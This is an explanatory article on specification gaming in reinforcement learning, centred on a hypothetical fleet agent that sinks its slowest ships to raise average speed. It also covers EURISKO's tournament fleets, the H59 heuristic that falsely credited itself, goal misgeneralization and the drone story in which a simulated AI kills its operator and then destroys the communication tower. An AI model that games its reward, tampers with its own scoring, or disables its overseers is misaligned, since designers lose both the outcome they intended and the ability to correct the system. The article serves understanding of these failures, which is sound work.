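# Specification gaming by reinforcement-learning agents: the fleet that sinks its slowest ships

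## The fleet example and the ideas needed to follow it

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving what its author wanted. Most known cases come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. The score is meant to measure how well the agent does what its designer wants, but the agent can sometimes raise it without doing so.

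In the fleet example, a naval staff orders an agent to bring a fleet to a certain location. The staff wants the ships there soon, so it rewards the agent for the fleet's average speed. The agent sinks the slowest ships, which raises the average speed of those still afloat, and earns a high score for delivering a smaller fleet. The staff would not accept this result, because it wants the ships and the people on them, and wants speed only so that the ships can be of use sooner. It never told the agent not to sink any of the ships, since no human captain would have needed the instruction.

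This version of the story is hypothetical, but it resembles the documented case of EURISKO, a program whose fleets won a science-fiction wargame tournament in the early 1980s.

### Reinforcement learning aboard the fleet

The word "reinforcement" comes from the study of animal learning. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists use it for an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to respond the same way in the same situation. Engineers applied the same principle to programs.

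The agent acts in time steps, which for the fleet might be an hour each. At each step it receives a description of the current state, including where the ships are, how fast each is going, how much fuel remains, and which ships are still afloat. It then chooses an action, which consists of a course and speed for every ship and any orders to fire. One step later, the fleet is in a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number computed by a rule the designers wrote. For the fleet, this reward is the average speed of the ships still afloat.

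The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In Barto's formulation, it assigns a probability to every available action in every state. An untrained policy might give "hold course" and "fire on the ship astern" roughly equal chances, and training changes those probabilities.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, which adds up the rewards still to come. Most researchers count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

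return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it at 90 percent, and the one after that at 81 percent. If γ is zero, only the next reward counts in training, and as γ approaches one, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. This matters for the fleet because the other ships might have to slow down or turn to open fire on a slow ship, which would lower the fleet's average speed for an hour. Barto points out that a learning system must often give up reward now to collect more over the long run. Here, the fleet would give up an hour's speed for a higher average over the rest of the voyage.

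Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that raise the return. Suppose that early on, when its orders are still close to random, the agent happens to order one ship to fire on a slow one, which sinks. The rewards for the rest of that voyage are higher than usual, so the training procedure makes the same order a little more likely in similar states. After enough voyages, the agent gives it routinely. The agent doesn't need to understand what a ship is or intend any harm or deceit. It receives a grade for its action, but no information about why the staff chose that grading or what they would have thought of the result.

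Animals do the same kind of thing. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. It began storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, each of which earned another fish. One can call that cheating, as people do with the agent that sinks its ships, but that description takes the viewpoint of whoever set the terms of the reward.

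### Specification gaming and its other names

Most later writers cite the definition in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a work by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is hard, the agent turned the red block upside down. This raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

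Specification gaming requires both a high score and a failure to do what the staff wanted. If the agent had run the fleet onto a reef, it would have failed the staff but also scored badly, so this would be poor seamanship rather than gaming. Nor would it be gaming to find a little-used channel and bring every ship in a day early, since the staff would be delighted with the result. Krakovna and colleagues give Move 37, the surprising and pivotal move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, as an example of such a welcome solution. They place the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. The fleet is a clear case of gaming, but recognising it still requires knowing what the staff wanted, which can't be learned from the reward alone.

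The learning algorithm is therefore not at fault. For someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find ways to raise an average, the sinking is an impressive success. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, which they take to include the training environment as well as the reward. Designers make assumptions without noticing them. The naval staff assumed that the number of ships would stay fixed. As long as it does, the average can rise only if at least one ship goes faster, so average speed is a tolerable measure of haste. But the staff gave the agent control of the guns, which let it change the number of ships.

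Many authors call specification gaming "reward hacking". *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treat the two terms as synonyms. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt describe reward hacking as the exploitation of gaps in misspecified proxy rewards. A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of the thing they want. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, a post about a boat-racing agent that went round in circles for points, explains that capturing exactly what one wants is often difficult or infeasible, so people frequently settle for an imperfect proxy that is easy to measure. In the fleet example, a tracking system measures speed minute by minute, but no instrument measures whether the fleet is where its commander needs it and fit to fight.

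Related terms are sometimes used more broadly. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, applies "reward hacking" to King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch turned his food and his daughter to gold, although the story involves no training. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is broader still: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It applies to schools and hospitals as well as software, and it describes what happens to the measure, whereas "specification gaming" describes the behaviour. A fleet's average speed is informative to an admiral who merely reads it in a report, but once rewards depend on it, a rise may mean only that there are fewer ships. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports a similar known fault in human players, who, in wargamers' terms, "play the game" instead of "playing the problem", for instance by gambling everything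 on the last turn because no enemy can punish them afterwards. The same work considers AI agents particularly prone to this unless their reward is carefully specified.

Two related problems are easy to confuse with the sinking. One is the harmful side effect. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, lists side effects separately from reward hacking and gives the example of a delivery robot that, told to be as quick as possible, spills coffee on the carpet or runs over a cat. The robot hits the cat only because it is in the way, whereas destroying the slow ship is what raises the fleet's average speed. The other problem is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the physical machinery that produces its reward. A fleet agent that broke into the computer and typed in a speed of 500 knots would be tampering, but the agent in the example leaves the rule and the instruments alone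 and changes the fleet they measure. Researchers classify tampering differently. Krakovna and colleagues count it among the challenges in solving specification gaming, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, a different failure discussed at the end of this section.

### What the staff wanted, what it wrote and what it got

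Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification, which help locate the error. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of the objective that fully matches the designers' wishes. The design specification is what they build into the system, usually a proxy. The revealed specification is the system's observed behaviour. In their example, a robot should ideally move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification could be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. As they describe it, the formula has no term for breaking the mug.

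The ideal specification for the fleet would be roughly to bring all the ships to the location with their crews alive and the vessels ready for duty, as early as those conditions allow. Even this is incomplete, because the staff would also object if the ships arrived with empty fuel tanks, collided with a fishing boat or cut through a neutral country's waters. They could keep adding objections for some time without being sure they had listed them all.

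The design specification is much shorter. It rewards the agent at each step with the mean speed of the ships still afloat. It omits both the ships' safety and the destination, though people who tell the story tend to notice only that safety is missing. Because the reward doesn't depend on getting anywhere, something else has to direct the fleet to the location, such as a simulator that keeps it on course.

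The revealed specification is what an observer would infer from watching a few voyages, which here is to sink the slow ships and then proceed. Rudner and Toner say that revealed behaviour can expose errors in the design. The fleet is an easy case because anyone watching the first simulated voyage would see the error. They are more concerned about errors that show only over long periods or at large scale. They cite social media platforms whose systems, built to keep users engaged, appear to have learned to show some of them disinformation and extremist content.

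### When the reward is right and the agent learns something else

The agent that sinks its slowest ships does exactly what its reward favours, so the failure lies in the gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. An agent can also fail when the reward is correct, by learning a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes specification gaming to the first kind of gap and goal misgeneralization to a gap between the design specification and the agent's revealed behaviour.

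In the standard demonstration, researchers trained an agent on video game levels where a coin always lay in the same place, then tested it on levels where they had moved the coin (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses that the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. But going to the end of the level had earned just as much in training, because the coin was always there.

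The fleet can fail in the same way. Suppose the staff corrects the reward so that the agent receives it only when every ship is afloat at the ordered location, and receives more for arriving early. Suppose also that this reward captures everything the staff wants. In every training voyage, though, the ordered location is the same port. When the staff then orders the fleet somewhere else, the agent brings all the ships promptly and undamaged to the old port.

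The two failures can be told apart by the reward each agent earns. The sinking agent earns more than an agent that keeps its fleet whole, while the agent that sails to the wrong port earns nothing. Shah and colleagues describe an example of the second failure, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned in training to follow a partner who knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward as it came in.

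Under their definition, the agent must also act competently. When the researchers turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues count that as an ordinary failure to generalize, because the agent was no longer pursuing anything coherent. When the agent skilfully followed the wrong partner, its competence made the result worse, since acting at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, well above what it got. An observer need only be able to describe the behaviour as doing some task well, even if the agent contains no representation of its goal or "desire" to pursue it.

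The two failures therefore need different remedies. If the staff varies the destination in training, going to the usual port no longer reliably earns reward, so training favors the intended rule. Shah and colleagues prevented the equivalent failure in the coin game by training on more varied levels. More varied voyages would not fix the agent rewarded for average speed, because it would just learn to sink slow ships in a wider range of conditions.

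The two failures can also occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites an experiment in which AI systems that were rewarded in training for minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and modify their reward. Both failures could also occur in the fleet example. Suppose the staff keeps the average-speed reward, and the slowest ship is last on the list in every training fleet. The agent may learn to sink whichever ship is last. If the fastest ship were last in a new fleet, the agent would sink it, and the staff would lose a ship and the average speed would fall.

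## Where the example comes from: EURISKO and the Traveller tournaments

The documented case closest to the ship-sinking agent is EURISKO, a program that the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat won a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame set in the science-fiction world of Traveller, with fleets that EURISKO had helped to design. Decades later he said that in 1982 his damaged ships had sunk themselves so that the rest of the fleet would count as more agile. This detail makes the story resemble the fleet example, but it is also the part with the weakest evidence.

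Players of Trillion Credit Squadron spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of starships, then fight one another's fleets. More than a hundred pages of rules set the costs and limits. Most battles need little tactical skill, because the designs of the two fleets usually determine who wins.

### How EURISKO designed a fleet

EURISKO worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any operation that had often succeeded. The program stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, as a named record with slots to fill in, so heuristics could modify one another as well as the designs. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports results in eight fields, including elementary mathematics and the design of computer chips.

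For the wargame, Lenat and his colleagues entered 146 new concepts by hand. Some were as broad as Game, Weapon and Damage, and others as narrow as MesonGun and NuclearDamper. A slot called Worth held a rating of a concept's usefulness, from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun began at 500. Over many simulated battles, ships that carried energy guns kept losing because opposing ships could buy enough armour to make the guns harmless, and the gun's worth fell to 100.

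Lenat also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with one enormous gun. The game's designers had modelled the problem with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix under fixed limits, and concluded that about twenty large ships were optimal. Nobody could check every alternative, because a ship had about fifty parameters, and even ten possible values for each would give 10⁵⁰ designs. A fleet could have up to a hundred ships.

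EURISKO altered a fleet, for example by changing the number of ships, their size or their weapons. It threw out any fleet that broke the game's rules and simulated a battle, which took two to thirty minutes. It then listed the differences between the winning and losing fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have been enough to favour the winner. It tested these against the records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles with those. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, the program kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth somewhat, then tried a very different design.

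The first alterations were random, but rules drawn from the battles soon guided later ones. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. The most general rule was that the right choice in this game is nearly always near an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, four below the limit, and most of them had an agility of 2, just above the minimum.

Some of the oddest ships came from accidents. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the enemy failed to hit it round after round. EURISKO made it a rule to include one such ship in every fleet, then searched for a ship that could destroy it. It found a slow, unarmoured vessel with the largest possible guidance computer and a single huge accelerator weapon. This vessel could just manage to hit a lifeboat, though ordinary warships would have destroyed it quickly.

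After every twelve hours or so of machine time, Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as significant, while he identified the rest and caught errors that would otherwise have wasted a lot of time.

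Johnson (1984) reports about 10,000 simulated battles in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, an article based partly on an interview with Lenat. Lenat's paper gives 1,300 hours of computing. These figures imply just under eight minutes per battle, which fits the range Lenat reports.

### The fleet of 1981

The first tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction of the event, reproduces the fleet list. Most of the ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which the rules made cheap to build.

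| Class | Number | Tonnage | Agility | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Armoured missile ship, the main line of battle |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Tender for carrying other ships |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Carrier of one very large gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Destroyer of enemy lifeboats |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | "Lifeboat", almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Small fighter |

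Nearly all the other entrants brought about twenty big, lightly armoured ships. In a typical battle, as Lenat describes it, the enemy's first volley destroyed about 15 of his 96 ships, and his destroyed about 5 of the enemy's 20. After the second volley he had 70 ships left against 11. After two more exchanges he had 46 against 1, and the next destroyed the last enemy ship. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later ones gave up within a round or two.

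The opponent in the final also had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, but he had no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could put his lifeboat in front, withdraw and repair all his other ships, and restart the battle as often as he liked. The opponent did his own calculations and surrendered.

EURISKO's designs also exploited smaller quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the 100 left after the first hit were still enough. Most of the ships also carried a single laser, useless in combat, to absorb damage, because the rules spread damage over a ship's systems unrealistically.

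Lenat writes that the win made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States. That may be a little generous, because *Note to Self* reports that the country had three such competitions that year, with different winners and no play-off. Its author does think EURISKO's fleet would have beaten the other two winners' fleets, which were conventional.

### The new rules of 1982

The tournament's directors were unhappy that such a bizarre fleet had won, and they changed the rules. They banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the lifeboat almost worthless, since its purpose was to protect the other ships during repairs. Lenat told Johnson that the directors also held back the final rules until about a week before the 1982 event. In the first year, that would have been too little time for the program to find a winning design.

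Many of EURISKO's designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still worked. Its preference for near-extremes quickly led it to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the 1981 ships had been slow and heavily armoured, but most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. Experienced players had jeered at the first fleet for having almost no large weapons, and they jeered at the second for having no large weapons and no armour. The opponent in the final again resigned without firing, this time because of Lenat's offensive ships.

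For 1983, the organisers planned to ban drop tanks (fuel tanks that a ship can jettison). Lenat explains that dropping them makes a ship faster but may strand it after the battle. In the 1981 fleet list, the main ships had an agility of 1 with the tanks attached and 2 without them. A real captain would think hard before throwing away the fuel for the journey home, but there is no penalty for being stranded in a game that ends with the battle. This is a well-documented case of a fleet giving up something its owner would need in order to score better on speed, though it gives up fuel rather than ships.

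EURISKO never played under the 1983 rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had asked him not to compete again and had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won, so he withdrew.

### Did the damaged ships sink themselves?

In 2009 Lenat gave the journalist Malcolm Gladwell a different account of the second year. He said the new rules had made a fleet's agility one of the criteria of success. EURISKO responded by having any damaged ship sink itself, which brought the fleet's agility back up. In a passage from Gladwell's article, reprinted in the game design blog post *How David Beats Goliath*, Lenat admits that such solutions were "socially horrifying".

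The game's published rules make the trick look worthwhile. Boleyn (2020) recalls in *Agility & Traveller Starships* that a single ship's agility came from the power left over after running its other systems, up to a limit set by its manoeuvre drive. A player in the forum thread *dumb high guard question* notes that a ship whose drive no longer works therefore has an agility of zero.

A fleet's agility counted as that of its least agile ship. A player in another thread, *Warship Roles*, explains that the two sides rolled dice to decide which would choose the range at which they fought, and adjusted the roll for the number of ships, the commander's skill and the lowest agility on each side. According to Carlobrand in *Variant initiative determination in High Guard '80*, the reasoning is that the fleet with higher acceleration can usually decide the range. If every ship in a fleet has an agility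 of 6 and a hit reduces one of them to 1, the whole fleet counts as 1. If the damaged ship then sinks itself, the fleet counts as 6 again.

The naval staff's reward in the fleet example is an average and not a minimum, but losing the slowest ship raises both.

The trick would have been pointless in 1981, when Lenat's fleet included ten ships with an agility of zero and could hardly score lower. It makes sense only for a fleet in which every ship is fast, and the 1982 fleet, as Lenat described it at the time, came closer to that. Even then, sinking a ship also changed the number of ships, which affected the same roll. In *dumb high guard question*, a player says that a ship without a working drive dropped out of the line of battle automatically, so it may have stopped counting even if it wasn't sunk. These were the standard rules, but the 1982 tournament used revised ones.

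The accounts from the time don't mention any scuttling. Lenat submitted his paper in August 1982, weeks after the second win. Its naval section includes details such as the crew of 101, but nothing about ships that sink themselves. Johnson's 1984 article doesn't mention them either. The omission isn't conclusive, because Lenat gave the 1982 fleet only a short passage, and scuttling wouldn't have come up in the final, where nobody fired a shot.

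A bigger reason for doubt is that the 2009 account conflicts with the earlier ones on points that are easier to check. In 2009 Lenat remembered the 1981 ships as having no defence and sinking after a single hit. In his paper, the 1981 ships are heavily armoured and the 1982 ships have no armour, so he seems to have merged the two fleets. *How David Beats Goliath* mentions a thousand ships, ten times the limit in the rules. Gladwell also wrote that Lenat gave the program no advice, which is hard to reconcile with Lenat's claim to 60 percent of the credit, and that EURISKO ran on a hundred computers for ten hours a night for about a month. That would be about 30,000 hours of computing, but Lenat's paper gives 1,300, and Johnson describes a single personal computer in Lenat's office.

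The story has also changed in the retelling. In *AI in the Military*, an online discussion, one writer says the new rules forced every fleet to include and defend expensive conventional warships, and that EURISKO destroyed its own before the enemy could attack. In that version the ships are undamaged, and destroying them has nothing to do with agility. A player in *CT Only*, a forum thread about EURISKO, lists "shoot your own slowest boat to keep fleet agility high" among Lenat's ideas. In this version the ship is slow but need not be damaged.

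A list of the 1982 fleet might help, but *Note to Self* reports an unsuccessful search for one. Lenat kept his source code confidential during his lifetime, but code for EURISKO turned up in public archives in 2023, and the following year a programmer showed it running on a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat wrote it for. Running it under the 1982 rules might show whether EURISKO would propose scuttling, but the run would lack Lenat's daily corrections and wouldn't show what he did at the table.

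The surviving code does show that EURISKO was a real program, which helps answer broader doubts about the story. A commenter on *How David Beats Goliath* quotes his own doctoral thesis from the 1980s, which called descriptions of EURISKO "curiously scant on details". One player in *CT Only* thinks it more likely that Lenat had help from a gaming club than that he had built an AI, but offers no evidence for the club.

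Lenat was in the best position to know whether he scuttled his own ships, and the standard rules would have given him a reason to. But he described the scuttling 27 years later, in an account that gets other things wrong, and nothing from the time supports it. It may well have happened, but it shouldn't be cited as an established fact.

### Loopholes, and whose intention counts

EURISKO was a heuristic search program, not a reinforcement-learning agent. It compared designs in simulated battles and wrote down rules about why the winners had won. It received no reward after each step and had no policy for training to adjust. Like the fleet agent, however, it kept or discarded designs based on a score that did not account for what a real navy would want.

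It is debatable whether EURISKO's fleets were specification gaming, since that requires a failure to achieve the intended outcome. Lenat intended to win the tournament under its rules, and he did. The organisers had wanted a contest between fleets of the kind they had imagined, and it went badly enough for them that they rewrote the rules twice. People who classify the fleets as specification gaming usually take the goal to have been winning within the spirit of the game, which was the organisers' goal but not one Lenat had ever adopted.

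Lenat called EURISKO's discoveries "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" and thought that few of them would apply to real ships. He had counted on such loopholes, because any hundred-page model of the world was bound to be incomplete. The other players applied lessons from real life and designed the kind of fleet that the organisers expected, whereas EURISKO had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions. If a navy had ordered the same fleet for actual use, the two extra crew members on each ship would have been wasted, and the design would have been a clear failure.

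A less ambiguous case arose inside EURISKO, where only Lenat's intention mattered. One of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues excitedly examined it, but at first could not see why it was so good. They then found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rated heuristics partly by what they had helped to discover, so H59 received credit for discoveries it had not contributed to.

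H59 is closer to reward tampering than to the sinking of ships, because it falsified the record from which the program calculated worth. It was also hard to stop, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard Lenat added. He finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

### The fleet with a destination, and the rogue drone

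No original source or documented run is known for the version in which an agent must bring a fleet to a location and earns reward for speed or fuel. The closest wording is the remark in *CT Only* about shooting the slowest boat. Only two changes separate it from the fleet example: a voyage replaces the battle, and average speed replaces agility. Stories about EURISKO have changed more than that. One online retelling, written from memory, turns the hobbyists into military officers and the tournament into a study by a military research agency.

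A more recent story shows how easily a hypothetical example can be mistaken for an experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's report, which *AI in the Military* reproduces, described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator gave the final approval. The drone earned points for destroying the sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes told it not to destroy them. Hamilton was quoted as saying that "we" then trained it to lose points for killing the operator, after which it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

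On June 2 the society added a correction. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it, in simulation or otherwise. A spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied any such simulation, in a statement reproduced in the forum thread *I'm sorry, Dave, I can't do that*. *When AI goes rogue*, a blog post, calls the correction odd because Hamilton had first spoken repeatedly of training the system and running a simulation, but nobody has produced evidence that one was run.

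Readers of that post noticed that if the drone needed the operator's approval to fire, killing the operator would have prevented it from ever earning another point. The story works only if the drone could fire whenever it heard no objection, which Hamilton didn't specify. Whether an exploit raises the reward depends on small details like this, and an imagined example can leave them out without anyone noticing. The fleet example is imaginary too, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind its central claim, that sinking the slowest ship raises the reward.

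## Why losing ships improves the score

For example, suppose a fleet has five ships with top speeds of 30, 28, 24, 18 and 10 knots (nautical miles per hour). If each sails at its top speed, the speeds add up to 110 and the mean is 22 knots. If the slowest ship sinks, the other four speeds add up to 100 and the mean is 25 knots. The reward rises by 3 knots, although no ship is going faster.

The table shows the fleet as the agent repeatedly sinks the slowest remaining ship. The last two columns apply if the ships travel as a convoy, which can go no faster than its slowest member.

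| Ships afloat | Mean of full speeds (knots) | Convoy speed (knots) | Time for 1,200 miles in convoy (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 22 | 10 | 120 |
| A, B, C, D | 25 | 18 | 66.7 |
| A, B, C | 27.3 | 24 | 50 |
| A, B | 29 | 28 | 42.9 |
| A | 30 | 30 | 40 |

### Which ships it pays to sink for speed

Suppose n ships have a mean speed of m, so that their speeds add up to nm. If a ship of speed x sinks, the remaining n − 1 ships have a mean of (nm − x)/(n − 1). Subtracting the old mean gives the change:

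change in mean = (nm − x)/(n − 1) − m = (m − x)/(n − 1)

This is positive whenever x is less than m, so losing any ship slower than average raises the reward, and losing the slowest ship raises it most. Losing E raises it by (22 − 10)/4, or 3 knots. Sinking D first would raise it by only 1 knot, and sinking C first would lower it by half a knot, because C is slightly faster than average.

Once E is sunk, the mean speed rises to 25, so C, at 24, is now below average. In any fleet with unequal speeds, the slowest ship is below the mean and sinking it raises the mean. The agent can therefore keep improving its score by sinking ships until all the survivors have the same speed. In this fleet, that leaves only A and gives the highest possible score.

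The gain from one sinking shrinks as the fleet grows, because the formula divides by n − 1. In a fleet of 50 ships with the same mean of 22 knots, losing a 10-knot ship would raise the mean by only about a quarter of a knot.

The example so far assumes that each ship sails at its own speed. If the five ships instead start in convoy, they all sail at 10 knots, the speed of the slowest. The agent could then raise the mean speed from 10 to 22 knots without sinking any, by letting them separate and sail at their own speeds. Whether the staff would object depends on why they wanted a fleet rather than five separate ships.

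Suppose the staff does want the ships together, and rewards convoy speed. Sinking E raises the reward from 10 knots to 18 and cuts a 1,200-mile passage from 120 hours to about 67. Unlike the rise from 22 to 25, this gain is not just statistical, because the four survivors arrive more than two days sooner. A commander might get the same benefit by leaving E to follow alone. But if the reward is the mean speed of every ship afloat, four ships at 18 knots and E at 10 average 16.4, and sinking E raises the average to 18. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer sinking E even when leaving it behind would serve the staff just as well.

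Convoy speed is also less sensitive than the mean to most losses. Sinking D while E is still afloat doesn't change convoy speed, and if two ships could do only 10 knots, the agent would have to sink both to raise it. Each of those sinkings would raise the mean immediately.

### Fuel condemns the fastest ship

Now suppose the staff wants to save fuel. At 10 knots over the 1,200 miles, A burns 430 tonnes, B 200, C 150, D 120 and E 100, for a total of 1,000 tonnes and an average of 200 per ship. The same formula applies, but the staff now wants a lower average, so the agent improves its score by losing a ship that burns more than average.

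That ship is A, the fastest. Without it the average falls to 142.5 tonnes. B burned exactly the original average, so sinking it first would have made no difference, but with A gone it burns the most of the ships left. Sinking B, C and D in turn lowers the average to 123.3, 110 and then 100 tonnes. This leaves only E, the first ship to sink under the speed reward. Sinking E at the start would have raised the average to 225 tonnes.

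Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite reports that some universities did something similar, rejecting their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

Rewarding low total fuel is worse than rewarding a low average, because every ship burns fuel and so losing any ship improves the score. The total falls to 570 tonnes without A and to 900 without E. It reaches zero if the agent sinks the whole fleet before it sails, whereas an average can't be calculated unless at least one ship survives.

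The agent can also save fuel by slowing down, and without a deadline it has little reason to stop slowing. *Regulating speed* (Faber, Huigen and Nelissen, 2017) explains the usual rule of thumb that the power a ship needs grows with the cube of its speed. A ship going 10 percent slower needs 27 percent less power, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. It also takes longer to cover each mile, so fuel per mile grows with the square of speed, and the saving per mile is 19 percent. *Speed management*, guidance from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, gives the same figures.

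By this rule, the five ships would burn 250 tonnes at 5 knots instead of 1,000 at 10. At 1 knot they would burn 10 tonnes and take fifty days.

At very low speeds, real ships burn more fuel per mile as they slow down. Calculations from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, show a fully laden bulk carrier burning the least fuel per mile at about 9 knots and more at lower speeds. One reason is that engines are often less efficient at low load. In an example that Faber and colleagues cite, slowing a ship by a third made its engine 12 percent less efficient. The ship still used 67 percent less fuel per hour, but it would have used 71 percent less if the engine's efficiency had stayed the same. A slower ship also has to run its auxiliary engines and boilers for longer, with no gain in their efficiency.

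An agent that had to keep its ships moving would probably settle on an economical speed, while one that could leave them in port with their engines off would burn no fuel. Either might defeat the purpose of sending the fleet. Brown, Kline and colleagues (2007) note in *Steaming on Convex Hulls* that navy ships' missions often prohibit moving slowly.

It may seem that getting rid of the slowest ship should save fuel as well as time. In this fleet it does the opposite if the others use their new freedom to speed up. At 10 knots A, B, C and D burn 900 tonnes between them. At 18 knots, by the square rule, they burn (18/10)² times as much:

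900 × 3.24 = 2,916 tonnes

The staff has lost a ship and its fuel bill has nearly tripled, from 1,000 tonnes to about 2,900.

The exact figure is unreliable. Adland, Cariou and Wolff analysed reports from 16 oil tankers in *Optimal ship speed and the cubic law revisited* (2020) and found that the cubic law held only near a ship's design speed. At the speeds the tankers actually sailed, fuel use could be much less sensitive to speed. The bulk carrier in SINTEF's figures burns about 145 kilograms per mile at 10 knots and 180 at 15, a rise of 24 percent, while the square rule predicts a rise of 125 percent.

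The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Sinking E saves 100 tonnes of fuel, so total fuel use rises if the other four ships burn at least 12 percent more by speeding up. Even on the bulk carrier's gentle curve, fuel use rises by that much well before 18 knots. Warships have different hulls and engines, but their fuel use would have to depend very little on speed for the sinking to save fuel.

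### A list the agent can edit

These rewards favour different sinkings, but they share the flaw that the agent can change which ships they cover. An average divides the total by the number of ships, which the agent can lower by sinking some. Dividing by the five ships that set out would remove this advantage, though it wouldn't make the reward safe in other respects.

The agent can raise the mean without sinking a ship if it has another way to remove one from the list. If the reward covered only ships that officially belonged to the fleet, transferring E to another squadron or reclassifying it as a floating depot would raise the mean by the same 3 knots. Staff who worried only about the agent using guns to sink ships could miss this.

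### Full speed in circles

The speed rewards also don't measure progress toward the destination, so a fleet steaming in circles at full speed scores as well each hour as one heading there. This second flaw would remain even if no ship could sink.

Suppose the agent receives the convoy's speed as its reward every hour, and the voyage ends when the fleet arrives. With all five ships, it collects 10 an hour for 120 hours, or 1,200. If it sinks E at the start, it collects 18 an hour for about 67 hours, which is also 1,200. Sinking E gains nothing because speed multiplied by time is distance, so every direct passage earns the same total. The agent can earn more by sailing in circles, for as long as the fuel lasts.

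Whether sinking a ship raises the score therefore depends on how the staff combines the hourly rewards. It does if the staff averages them over the voyage, if every training voyage lasts a fixed number of hours, or if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the direct passage is worth about 700 with all five ships and about 880 without E. But five ships circling forever at 10 knots would earn 1,000, more than either direct passage. Sinking E and circling forever with the other four at 18 knots would earn the most, 1,800.

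A simulator that holds the fleet on course would prevent circling. OpenAI's boat-racing agent had no such constraint, and Rudner and Toner describe how it looped endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly set itself on fire, and didn't finish the race.

### People who changed who counted

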